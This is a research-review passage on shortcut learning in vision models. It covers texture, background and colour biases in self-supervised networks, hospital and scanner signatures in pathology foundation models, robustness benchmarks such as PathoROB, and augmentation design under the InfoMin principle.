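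Some augmentations increase a model's reliance on texture and others reduce it. In supervised training, switching from central crops to random ones lowered a ResNet-50's shape bias from 28.4 to 19.5 per cent. A random crop may cut off most of a dog's outline but still contain plenty of fur. Adding colour distortion to the random crops raised shape bias to 25.8 per cent, and adding blur and noise as well raised it to 36.1. When Hermann and colleagues also required each crop to cover at least 64 per cent of the image, shape bias reached 48.7 per cent, though ImageNet accuracy was three points lower than with ordinary random crops. This trade-off is a problem for view matching, because SimCLR needs aggressive cropping to learn a good representation and cropping favours texture.

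Architecture had less effect on shape bias. A ResNet-50 with its convolutions replaced by local attention had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the convolutional version. Convolutional networks can also learn shape. On pictures of large letters built from small ones, a ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one when the labels required it. The texture bias therefore seems to come mainly from the training images, including the effects of augmentation.

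### Objections to cue-conflict images

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture. This accounts for much of SimCLR's score. The share of images SimCLR classified by shape was only 3.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary supervised network's, while the share it classified by texture was 18.8 points lower. If only the texture figure had changed, shape bias would still have risen from 21.9 to 31.5 per cent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, using an invented example in which a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

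They also found that many of the images are hard to recognise at all. When supervised convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, they named the shape only 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent. Ignoring all classes outside the test, as is usual, raised these figures to 20 and 30 per cent. People often disagreed about the textures too.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture picks up more texture. Instead of using style transfer, they removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but 28 per cent when they cut the picture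 into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. By the paper's own measurements, nearly the same filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The network would probably have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. The experiment does show that a network can favour texture when cues conflict and still recognise ordinary photographs with weakened texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that cue-conflict tests measure which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much normal recognition depends on each.

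Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images and records how highly the model ranks the correct class among all the classes. The choice of test changes some conclusions. When they compared three self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised baseline that used only random crops, REFINED-BIAS showed a significant shift towards shape, but the cue-conflict images showed none. The pattern was reversed for networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to their input.

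They count these results in favour of REFINED-BIAS because they expected contrastive learning to favour shape and adversarial training to have no effect. The results are therefore weak independent evidence that contrastive learning favours shape. The new test also measures shape on classes such as clocks and texture on classes such as strawberries, so a difference in how well a model recognises those classes can look like a preference for shape or texture. Results from other replacement tests can also depend on the method. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) found that how closely its ranking of models matched the cue-conflict ranking depended on how the researchers smoothed or shuffled the pictures.

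All three DINOv2 models that Kim and colleagues examined showed a significant shape bias on both tests, so not every newer self-supervised model has the texture bias of the early contrastive networks.

### Can newer models recognise an arrangement of parts?

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured shape recognition without setting it against texture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, and then a different object, such as an elephant, when rearranged. The two pictures contain the same colours and local patterns. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, so random guessing among the nine categories would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

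A DINOv2 model scored 61.1 per cent on the anagrams, while a supervised vision transformer of similar size scored 23.6 and a supervised ResNet-50 scored 16.7. Models trained to match images with text also did well, and one SigLIP model reached 77.8 per cent. DINOv2 learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so its lead over the supervised transformer can't be attributed to self-supervision alone. As a check, the researchers tested BagNets, which can only use small patches of an image. The best one reached 61.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet but 5.5 per cent on the anagrams. A model can evidently classify many photographs correctly without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

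Across 86 models, anagram scores correlated only 0.64 with cue-conflict shape bias. Training on stylised images, a remedy for texture bias, raised shape bias considerably but improved the anagram score little or not at all.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the models' representations of pairs of pictures. Some pairs used the same pieces to show different objects, and others used different pieces to show the same kind of object. In a ResNet-50, sharing pieces made the representations more similar than sharing a category did, even in the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large model trained with text, sharing pieces no longer affected similarity by the last layers. Among the DINOv2 models, those with higher anagram scores placed pictures of the same category closer together, with a correlation of 0.94. The pictures were black on grey, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when colour competes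 with shape.

### Do DINOv2's nearest neighbours share colours?

A direct test of grouping by colour would check whether a model represents a photograph of a red bird as more similar to one of a blue bird or one of a red car. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, came close to this test, but measured similarity by class and by colour on separate sets of photographs.

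To measure low-level similarity, the researchers scored 2,000 photographs on colour warmth (the balance of red and blue), density of edges and roughness of texture. For each property, they grouped the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, making nine groups in all. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. By chance, 15.2 per cent of neighbours would. In the early layers of every model, more than 48 per cent did. This share fell markedly in the later layers of two supervised classifiers, but in DINOv2 it stayed close to its early level. Colour alone followed the same pattern.

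They measured semantic similarity by comparing the names people had given to the objects in neighbouring photographs. Agreement rose through the layers of DINOv2 and both classifiers. In DINOv2's late layers, neighbouring photographs were therefore similar in both content and appearance. For example, the neighbours of a photograph of a dog on a lawn also showed dogs, nearly all outdoors and mostly on similar grass. The neighbours in the supervised models had more varied backgrounds.

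Photographs of the same kind of object often share colours, so neighbours can match in colour even if colour doesn't affect distance. But this can't easily explain the difference between the models, because the classifiers' neighbours also became more alike in meaning while sharing fewer low-level properties. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that DINOv2's objective rewards detail beyond the class. Their DINOv2 model was also more than three times the size of either classifier, which may have given it the capacity to keep more detail. They included DINOv3 only in a comparison of layers, so it is unclear whether the colour result extends to it.

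Nearest neighbours are less informative about masked autoencoders. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) notes that these models generally have weaker neighbourhood structure than DINO and DINOv2. Poor retrieval by class therefore doesn't show that their features lack class information, so probes are especially useful for these models.

### What do colour probes find?

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, trained linear probes on eleven models to predict the colours of the main object and the background in about 8,000 small photographs. For DINOv2 and supervised transformers, object colour was easier to predict than background colour, by 7 to 11 percentage points. For two masked autoencoders, the difference was 2 points or less. These two models gave the best predictions of background colour, and the larger DINOv2 model gave the worst. A plausible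 reason is that a masked autoencoder has to reconstruct pixels across the whole image, whereas a model trained to match views can discard a background that changes from crop to crop.

Differences in the models' training data and size could also contribute. To get one vector per picture, Igali and Shamoi averaged the masked autoencoder's patches, which gives weight to the background, whereas they used a single summary vector for supervised transformers.

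They also compared distances between images of plain colour samples with human colour categories. Masked autoencoders matched the human categories most closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.67, while the best of the other models, a DINOv2, reached 0.58. Because these images differed only in colour, the result doesn't imply that masked autoencoders group photographs by colour when the objects differ too.

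A colour probe's success on ordinary photographs may come partly from recognising the object rather than from the colour of the pixels. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, trained probes to predict an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, and tested them on kinds of object absent from the training data. Across four sizes of DINOv2, accuracy was 71 to 81 per cent with colour photographs and 46 to 52 per cent with greyscale ones, compared with 14 per cent for always choosing the most common colour. The representation of a banana in greyscale therefore still contains clues that bananas are yellow, presumably because it resembles the representations of other yellow things.

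A successful probe does not show that a model uses what the probe finds. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on a texture-biased ResNet-50, and the probes identified the shape in a cue-conflict image 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Yet the network's own classifier still classified these images mostly by texture.

### How much does the background contribute?

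In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes to match the surroundings. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Placing the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

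The researchers then pasted objects onto backgrounds in nearly a million new combinations, ranging from closely matched to very poorly matched. All 35 models in the study became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing between 9 and 19 points from the best matches to the worst. Nature scenes caused most of the interference. With some indoor and street scenes, accuracy was higher for objects less closely related to the scene.

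Nearly all these models had learned from class labels or text, so models can rely on background without being trained by view matching. BEiT models, which are trained first by masked prediction and then on labels, were among the best at naming objects from the background alone. But Bersch and colleagues used DINOv2 and masked autoencoders only to check their measure of mismatch, and didn't test how well either recognised the pasted objects.

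View matching can pick up backgrounds because the usual augmentations treat a subject and its surroundings alike, as Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) point out in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*. They propose replacing backgrounds as a remedy. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) reports that the original DINO grouped pictures of various primates by their surroundings, with one group behind fencing and another of distant primates among branches. DINOv2 more often grouped primates by type, and it placed siamangs together across varied settings. These examples cover only one group of animals, but they fit the larger DINOv2 model's low background-colour score.

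Shape bias is a poor predictor of how much a model relies on the background. Doshi and colleagues compared their models on ImageNet-9, which tests whether a classifier follows the object or the background. Preference for the object correlated at 0.76 with the anagram score but only 0.32 with cue-conflict shape bias, so a model can prefer shape to texture and still depend heavily on the background.

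## Do pathology models group tissue by hospital instead of disease?

Tissue slides test whether a model relies on shortcut features more clearly than ordinary photographs do. The same cancer can look different depending on which laboratory prepared and scanned the slide, and a model meant for diagnosis should ignore that difference. In ordinary photographs, colour and background often correlate with the object, so it can be hard to tell whether a model that groups by them is making a mistake.

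### How a slide gets its hospital's appearance

To make a slide, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and paraffin, then cuts a thin section. It stains the section with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces a digital image. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* how each step can affect the image. Freezing and formalin produce different artefacts, the stain's formula and timing affect its colour, and scanners differ in calibration, resolution and compression. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences between their slides are biological. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* adds that slides vary even within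 a single laboratory, and that these technical differences can alter the visible structure of the tissue as well as its colour.

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into small patches and make training views from those. Two views of a patch start with the same stain, sharpness and compression, while patches from other hospitals often differ in all three. Recolouring each view separately makes the stain a less reliable cue, but it doesn't remove every trace of the scanner or of how the laboratory preserved the tissue.

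Recognising the hospital narrows the search for a positive but doesn't identify it. If five hospitals each supply a fifth of the patches, knowing the hospital rules out about four-fifths of the negatives, which provides 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5). The exact tint of a slide can narrow the search further. Training methods without negatives can also reward models for using stain. Several recent pathology models use DINOv2, which includes masked prediction, and the stain in the visible part of a patch is a good guide to the stain in the hidden part.

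### Ten models, five cancers and five centres

A model might represent the hospital for these reasons, but that doesn't show that hospitals affect which patches end up close together. To test this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten public models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection. They chose five cancer types and five medical centres, which gave 20 usable combinations. They took ten patches from each of ten slides per combination, or 2,000 patches in all.

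Their *robustness index* looks at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, by cosine distance. It divides the total number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the total number from the same centre:

$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours of the same class}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Suppose the index uses five neighbours instead of 50, and the nearest neighbours of a breast-cancer patch from centre A are two breast patches from A, one breast patch from B and two colon patches from A. Three share its class and four share its centre, so the index is 3/4, or 0.75. The two breast patches from A count towards both totals.

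An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than centre on which patches have similar representations. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the older Phikon's 0.84. An index near 1 doesn't by itself show that a model is good. Representations scattered at random would also score about 1, because a randomly chosen patch in this dataset has about a 21 per cent chance of sharing a given patch's cancer type and the same chance of sharing its centre.

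Using most models' representations, linear classifiers could identify the medical centre a tissue sample came from almost perfectly. With Phikon-v2's representations, they identified the centre 99.3 per cent of the time and the cancer type 83.0 per cent of the time. Models that were better for predicting cancer type also tended to be better for predicting the centre, so de Jong and colleagues asked whether some of the accuracy on cancer types came from recognising centres.

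For each patch that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong, they then counted how many of the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class came from the patch's own centre. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both, so the figure would be about 20 per cent if the model's features were unaffected by the centre. For Phikon-v2, it was over 95 per cent among the closest neighbours, so when the classifier mistook a breast cancer for a colon cancer, the colon patches behind the error nearly always came from the same centre.

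### PathoROB uses a different index

De Jong and researchers from several institutions later developed PathoROB, a larger benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. It includes slides from TCGA, Camelyon (lymph nodes from Dutch breast-cancer patients) and a collection of oesophageal cancers. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, dates the journal article to June 2026.

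PathoROB also has a robustness index, but it ignores neighbours that share both class and centre, as well as those that share neither. If SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre, the index is

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{SO}}{\text{SO} + \text{OS}}$$

The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1, and class and centre have equal influence at 0.5. The patch in the earlier example has one SO neighbour and two OS neighbours, so its PathoROB index is 1/3, compared with 0.75 on the first index. If it had 20 breast neighbours from A instead of two, the first index would rise to 21/22, or about 0.95, but the PathoROB index would stay at 1/3.

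For a given set of neighbours, de Jong and colleagues' index is below 1 exactly when PathoROB's is below 0.5, because both conditions mean that OS exceeds SO. But UNI2-h scores 0.93 on de Jong and colleagues' index, which is below 1, and 0.76 on PathoROB's, which is well above 0.5. The formulas alone can't explain this disagreement. The studies used different slides and numbers of neighbours, and PathoROB excludes patches from the same slide.

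Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) investigated problems with PathoROB's index in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, using 20 pathology models. On Camelyon, the index used each patch's 11 nearest neighbours. When these all shared the patch's class and medical centre, as they often did, the patch contributed nothing to the index. Only 10 to 46 per cent of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different subsets of the data. It also gives a very close neighbour the same weight as a more distant one.

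Grisi and colleagues therefore measure distances. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and the five nearest of another class from the same centre. If the average distances to these groups are $d_{\text{SO}}$ and $d_{\text{OS}}$, the margin is

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}$$

The margin is positive when tissue of the same class is closer than tissue from the same centre. If the same-class patches are 0.2 away on average and the same-centre patches 0.3 away, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Each patch has its own margin, so researchers can report the median and look for patches where the model does badly.

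The table shows six models on all three measures. The PathoROB figures are averages over three datasets, while the margins are medians on Camelyon alone.

| Model | De Jong and colleagues' index | PathoROB index | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | −0.21 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
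| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| *Equal influence* | *1* | *0.5* | *0* |

The measures rank these models similarly. On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin. Even for Virchow2, 12.9 per cent of patches had a zero or negative margin, and for Phikon-v2 the figure was 93.2 per cent. Median margins were generally higher on the other two datasets, but every model had a negative average margin on the worst tenth of patches in each of the three datasets.

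Nearest-neighbour accuracy can be high even when a model groups tissue by hospital. Phikon-v2's representations gave 95.4 per cent accuracy at telling tumour from normal tissue on Camelyon, despite its negative margin. A patch's nearest neighbours are often from the same centre and of the same class, so the classifier does well as long as the labelled set includes that centre, which it would not for a new hospital.

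Grisi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 model trained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although its representations were slightly worse for recognising tumours. Training on slides may therefore teach a network hospital-specific features along with the biology, but the comparison can't establish this because the models also differ in size, data and training method.

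### What happens when a hospital predicts the diagnosis?

Grouping by hospital does the most harm when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the labelled data. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) created this link using Camelyon slides from two hospitals. They trained linear classifiers on frozen representations to separate tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 patches each time. In the balanced training set, half of each hospital's patches showed tumour. In the most extreme set, every tumour patch came from one hospital and every normal patch from the other. The test set always reversed this extreme pairing.

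Accuracy was above 90 per cent after balanced training and fell below chance after the most extreme training. Nothing in the extreme training set shows whether the labels refer to tumours or hospitals, so the below-chance result is a less serious failure than it seems, but it does show that hospital was the easier distinction for the classifier to learn. Accuracy also dropped considerably in the more realistic intermediate case, where 83 per cent of one hospital's patches and 17 per cent of the other's showed tumour, even though the training set contained thousands of counterexamples.

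Grisi and colleagues ran similar tests on 20 models and found that those with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the link between centre and class grew stronger. The rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.93 when the test patches came from centres in the training data. The way a model groups patches therefore helps predict how easily a classifier built on it will pick up the shortcut.

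Hospital signatures can also inflate published results. Howard and colleagues trained supervised networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features from TCGA slides. They compared ordinary cross-validation, in which one hospital's slides can appear in both training and test data, with a version that kept all of a hospital's slides in one or the other. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 became harder to predict under the second method and 20 were no longer detectable.

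### How much of the signature is colour?

*Stain normalisation* shifts the colours of every patch towards a common standard before a model processes it. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours, while the Macenko method estimates how much of each stain is present and adjusts each stain separately. If slides from different hospitals differed only in colour, and normalisation worked perfectly, a classifier could no longer tell which hospital a slide came from.

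Kömen and colleagues applied both normalisation methods to patches, then passed the patches through nine pathology models. Normalisation made the hospital harder to identify in every case. For most models, though, a linear classifier still identified the source correctly over 80 per cent of the time among five sources of lung-cancer slides, and over 97 per cent of the time between the two Camelyon hospitals. Normalisation also improved the tumour classifiers trained on unbalanced data, but they remained far less accurate than those trained on balanced data.

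Normalisation reduced the accuracy of nearest-neighbour and nearest-average classifiers more than that of linear classifiers. The first two depend on distance, so colour seems to affect how the models group patches more than whether the hospital can be identified. A model can still encode subtler traces of the hospital after normalisation removes the main colour differences.

Howard and colleagues looked for the signature in the images themselves by training a supervised network to identify which site submitted each TCGA slide. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network ranks a random slide from a given site above a random slide from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. The average ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer, and it stayed above 0.85 with every form of normalisation, including conversion to greyscale, which had the largest effect.

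Greyscale conversion removes hue but keeps the darkness of the stain, so staining could still be the main cause. Texture offers better evidence of a cause other than staining. Howard and colleagues measured how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, and normalisation hardly reduced the differences between sites on these measures.

*Stain augmentation* randomly changes the colours during training instead of standardising them. Howard and colleagues found that their network could still identify the site when trained this way. This shows that the images contain other usable cues, but the network was trained with site labels, which favoured learning those cues. A self-supervised model trained with the same colour changes might use them less. Testing this would require training the same self-supervised model with and without stain augmentation and comparing which images become neighbours,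 which none of these experiments did.

Correcting both the colours and the representations doesn't fully solve the problem either. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that performance still dropped across centres after the PathoROB researchers combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction for differences between centres.

### Could the patients explain the difference?

A model might separate two hospitals because their patients have different diseases. In the TCGA breast-cancer slides, Howard and colleagues found that age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status and several other characteristics varied significantly between sites. Tumour stage varied by site in all six cancer types. De Jong and colleagues matched cancer types across centres, but the patients could still differ in stage or ancestry.

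These recorded differences are too weak to account for the whole signature. When Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the site from clinical characteristics alone, the average area under the curve was 0.623, compared with at least 0.964 from the images. The comparison covers only the patient characteristics in the records, so we can't use it to calculate exactly how much of the signature comes from slide preparation.

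Comparing scans of the same slide from different scanners rules out differences between patients. The PLISM dataset contains sections from 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Matching locations are aligned across all 91 combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses the dataset to test seven pathology models. Given a patch from one scanner, each model had to find the same piece of tissue among 256 patches with the same stain from another scanner. The success rate ranged from 75.2 per cent for Midnight-12k to 97.8 per cent for H-optimus-0.

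For Midnight-12k, a different piece of tissue was therefore closer about a quarter of the time, and only the scanning could have caused this. Success rates were lower, at 56.0 to 83.0 per cent, when the stain changed and the scanner stayed the same. This doesn't prove that stain matters more than scanner, because each staining protocol needs its own section and neighbouring sections don't contain exactly the same cells.

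### Fine-tuning models to ignore the scanner and stain

Further training can reduce how much a pathology model groups tissue by hospital. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten existing models at Waiv (formerly Owkin Dx). The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved.

Phikon-v2 showed the clearest change after fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues clustered its representations of Camelyon patches and measured how well the clusters matched the medical centre and the presence of metastasis. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Before fine-tuning, the index was 0.46 for centre and 0.00 for metastasis. Afterwards, it was 0.01 for centre and 0.67 for metastasis. The fine-tuning data included none of the five centres, so the model hadn't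 just learned to ignore those hospitals.

Patches from three of the five centres, which all used the same type of scanner, formed a single cloud in a two-dimensional plot of the original clusters. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clouds. In this model, the scanner, or something that went with it, seems to have affected the grouping more than other differences between the three hospitals did.

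However, the paper has no methods section. It describes the procedure as "lightweight" and "label-free" but doesn't specify the training objective, the fine-tuning data or any augmentations. Neither does Waiv's page for one of the released models. The results show that further training can greatly weaken the hospital signature, but they don't show whether augmentation was responsible.

The 2026 study that used PLISM introduces an alternative, SPECTRA, which changes what positive pairs have in common. Each training step uses 900 tissue locations, each imaged with the same two combinations of scanner and stain. For a patch from the first combination, the positive is the same location in the second, and the negatives are the other 899 locations in the second. Because all the candidates share a scanner and stain, the network can't use either to pick out the positive and has to recognise the tissue.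 SPECTRA trains small sets of added weights, which make up less than 5 per cent of the model, and leaves the original weights fixed.

Five models appear in both studies. The table gives their average PathoROB index before and after each procedure.

| Model | Before (Waiv) | After (Waiv) | Before (SPECTRA) | After (SPECTRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
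| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The methods may differ even though their gains are similar. SPECTRA's figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, selecting versions after only 100 to 200 steps. The procedure varies scanner and stain together, so its success supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't show how much of the shortcut was colour.

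Models can also reach a high index without fine-tuning. Atlas 2 ranks first in Filiot and colleagues' ranking, at 0.93, ahead of all their own models. According to *Atlas 2* (2026), its developers trained it on 5.5 million slides from three institutions, but they also enlarged the model and changed the training recipe, so the number of slides may not explain its robustness.

Removing the signature could also remove useful biology. Filiot and colleagues report no overall trade-off. Their average performance on a set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and predictions of gene activity improved for nine of the ten models. SPECTRA raised average scores on similar tasks for all seven of its models. But on one patch-classification task built from TCGA, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the average drop in those 20 was 5.0 points.

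The loss might mean that the models no longer represent some real features of the tissue, or that they have stopped exploiting a flaw in TCGA. Each source-site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a site's signature can reveal the diagnosis. The SPECTRA experiments can't distinguish these explanations. A test on the same cancers from hospitals outside TCGA could, because accuracy there should fall only if the models have lost real features of the tissue.

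## Which augmentations weaken the shortcut?

To weaken a shortcut, an augmentation should make the unwanted feature differ between the two views of an image and keep the wanted feature in both. If you recolour two crops of a red car separately, one may be purple and the other orange, but both still show a car. This requires knowing which features are unwanted and choosing how strongly to change them.

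### How much information should two views share?

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, express this rule through mutual information. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its class, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ its two views. Suppose each view still reveals as much about the class as the whole image does. The information that the views share then splits into two parts:

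$$I(v_1;v_2) = I(x;y) + I(v_1;v_2\mid y)$$

The first part is the information about the class. The second is what the views have in common once you know the class, such as the colour of this particular car. Neither part can be negative, so the views share the least when the second part is zero. Tian and colleagues call this the InfoMin principle. Among all pairs of views that keep the class information, the best pair shares as little as possible.

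Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cars and birds, each in one of eight equally common colours. The class provides 1 bit of information and the colour 3 bits, so two unaltered views share 4 bits. Giving each view its own random colour cuts this to 1 bit, the minimum needed to identify the class. If the crops are also so tight that some miss the car or bird, the views share less than 1 bit and the network starts to lose information about the class. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as augmentation gets stronger.

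Tian and colleagues found this pattern when they trained MoCo on ImageNet for 100 epochs at different strengths. Accuracy was highest when the smallest allowed crop covered 20 per cent of the picture. Allowing crops down to 8 per cent, the usual limit in supervised training, could lower accuracy by more than a percentage point. For colour changes, they tried strengths from 0.125 to 2.5 and got the best results at about 1, which is also SimCLR's setting. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) reports a similar curve, with poor representations when the views share too much or too little.

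Whether an augmentation helps depends on what information the views still share, as well as how much. In the example, an augmentation that hid the object and kept its colour would leave 3 shared bits, fewer than the original 4, but would make classification impossible. An experiment by Tian and colleagues shows the same problem in real pictures. It used a blurred copy of each picture as one view and the leftover fine detail as the other. The views shared the most information at a blur width of 0.7. Changing the blur in either direction from there reduced the shared information, but accuracy rose before falling when the blur increased and only fell when it decreased.

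Their most direct test of the design rule used videos of a digit moving over a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single image that shared only chosen features with a later frame. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen representations. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90 per cent for both the digit and the background.

| Features the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
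|---|---|---|---|
| Background, digit and position | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Digit only | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position only | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |

When the views shared the digit, its position and the background, the network learned almost nothing about the digit, with an error of 88.8 per cent. Changing the background between views lowered that error to 14.5 per cent, but the network then learned almost nothing about the background. The digit had also become the new shortcut, because the position error was 13.7 pixels when the views shared both digit and position, compared with 3.95 when they shared only position. Removing one shortcut may therefore lead the network to rely on the next easiest feature and neglect the others.

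The InfoMin argument assumes an encoder that keeps all the information the views share and nothing else. Real encoders don't have to do this, since they can minimise InfoNCE while ignoring a shared feature. DINOv2 also fits the argument poorly. Moutakanni and colleagues found that giving both views the same colour changes reduced its accuracy only slightly, even though this should have left the views sharing a lot of surplus colour information.

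### What does each operation in the standard recipe change?

*Rescuing Easy Samples in Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Wang, Krajsek and Scharr, 2025) lists the common augmentations as random cropping and resizing, horizontal flips, colour changes, greyscale conversion, blur, solarisation and equalisation. Each leaves some low-level statistics intact, and a network can use those to match views unless another augmentation changes them.

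| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves largely intact |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and resize | Position, scale and visible parts | Colours, lighting and local texture |
| Brightness | Overall lightness | Hue, edges and relative texture |
| Contrast | Difference between light and dark areas | Hue and the position of edges |
| Saturation | Vividness of the colours | Hue and the greyscale picture |
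| Hue | All colours, by the same angle on the colour circle | Hue differences within the picture, texture |
| Greyscale | Removes hue and saturation | Light and dark areas, edges and texture |
| Blur | Removes fine detail | Colours and broad shapes |
| Solarisation | Inverts the bright pixels | Dark pixels and most edges |

*Enhancing Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical crop size of 20 to 100 per cent of the picture and a default brightness factor of 0.6 to 1.4. The usual practice is to blur half the views with a Gaussian filter 0.1 to 2 pixels wide. Some methods treat the two views differently. MoCo v3, for example, blurs the second view only 10 per cent of the time.

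Under SimCLR's colour settings, both views keep their original colours in only 2.6 per cent of pairs, if recolouring and conversion to grey are independent. Each view then keeps its original colours with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Changing the colours still leaves some colour cues. A hue change shifts every hue in a picture by the same angle around the colour circle, so a red flower on a green lawn might become a yellow flower on a cyan lawn, with the two hues still a third of the circle apart. A picture with only one hue also keeps only one. A network could use these relations to match views even if the colours themselves are unreliable.

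These augmentations weaken the texture shortcut less than the colour shortcut. Blur is the only operation in the table aimed mainly at fine detail, and if each view has an independent one-in-two chance of being blurred, a quarter of pairs contain no blur. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that a classifier built on SimCLR classified images by texture more often than by shape.

Researchers can also add more operations. Tian and colleagues combined the usual crops, colour changes and blur with shuffled image tiles and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from a list. Their ResNet-50 reached 73.0 per cent under linear evaluation on ImageNet after 800 epochs. MoCo v2 reached 71.1 per cent after 800 epochs, and SimCLR reached 69.3 per cent after 1,000. The 1.9-point gain over MoCo v2 is the fairer comparison because its training set-up was closer to theirs. Tian and colleagues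 didn't test whether the network relied less on colour or texture.

### Replacing the background

Background replacement needs to tell a subject from its surroundings, so Ryali and colleagues trained a network to find the main subject of a photograph without any human labels. They used its output to cut subjects out and tried three kinds of replacement:

- fill the background with a plain shade of grey
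- use the background of another photograph in the batch
- use random backgrounds in the positive pair, and add a negative that puts a different subject on the anchor's background

The third method penalises a network for matching backgrounds. If the anchor is a dog on a lawn, the positive might be the same dog on a beach, and the extra negative might be a car on the lawn. A network that relied on background would match the anchor to the car.

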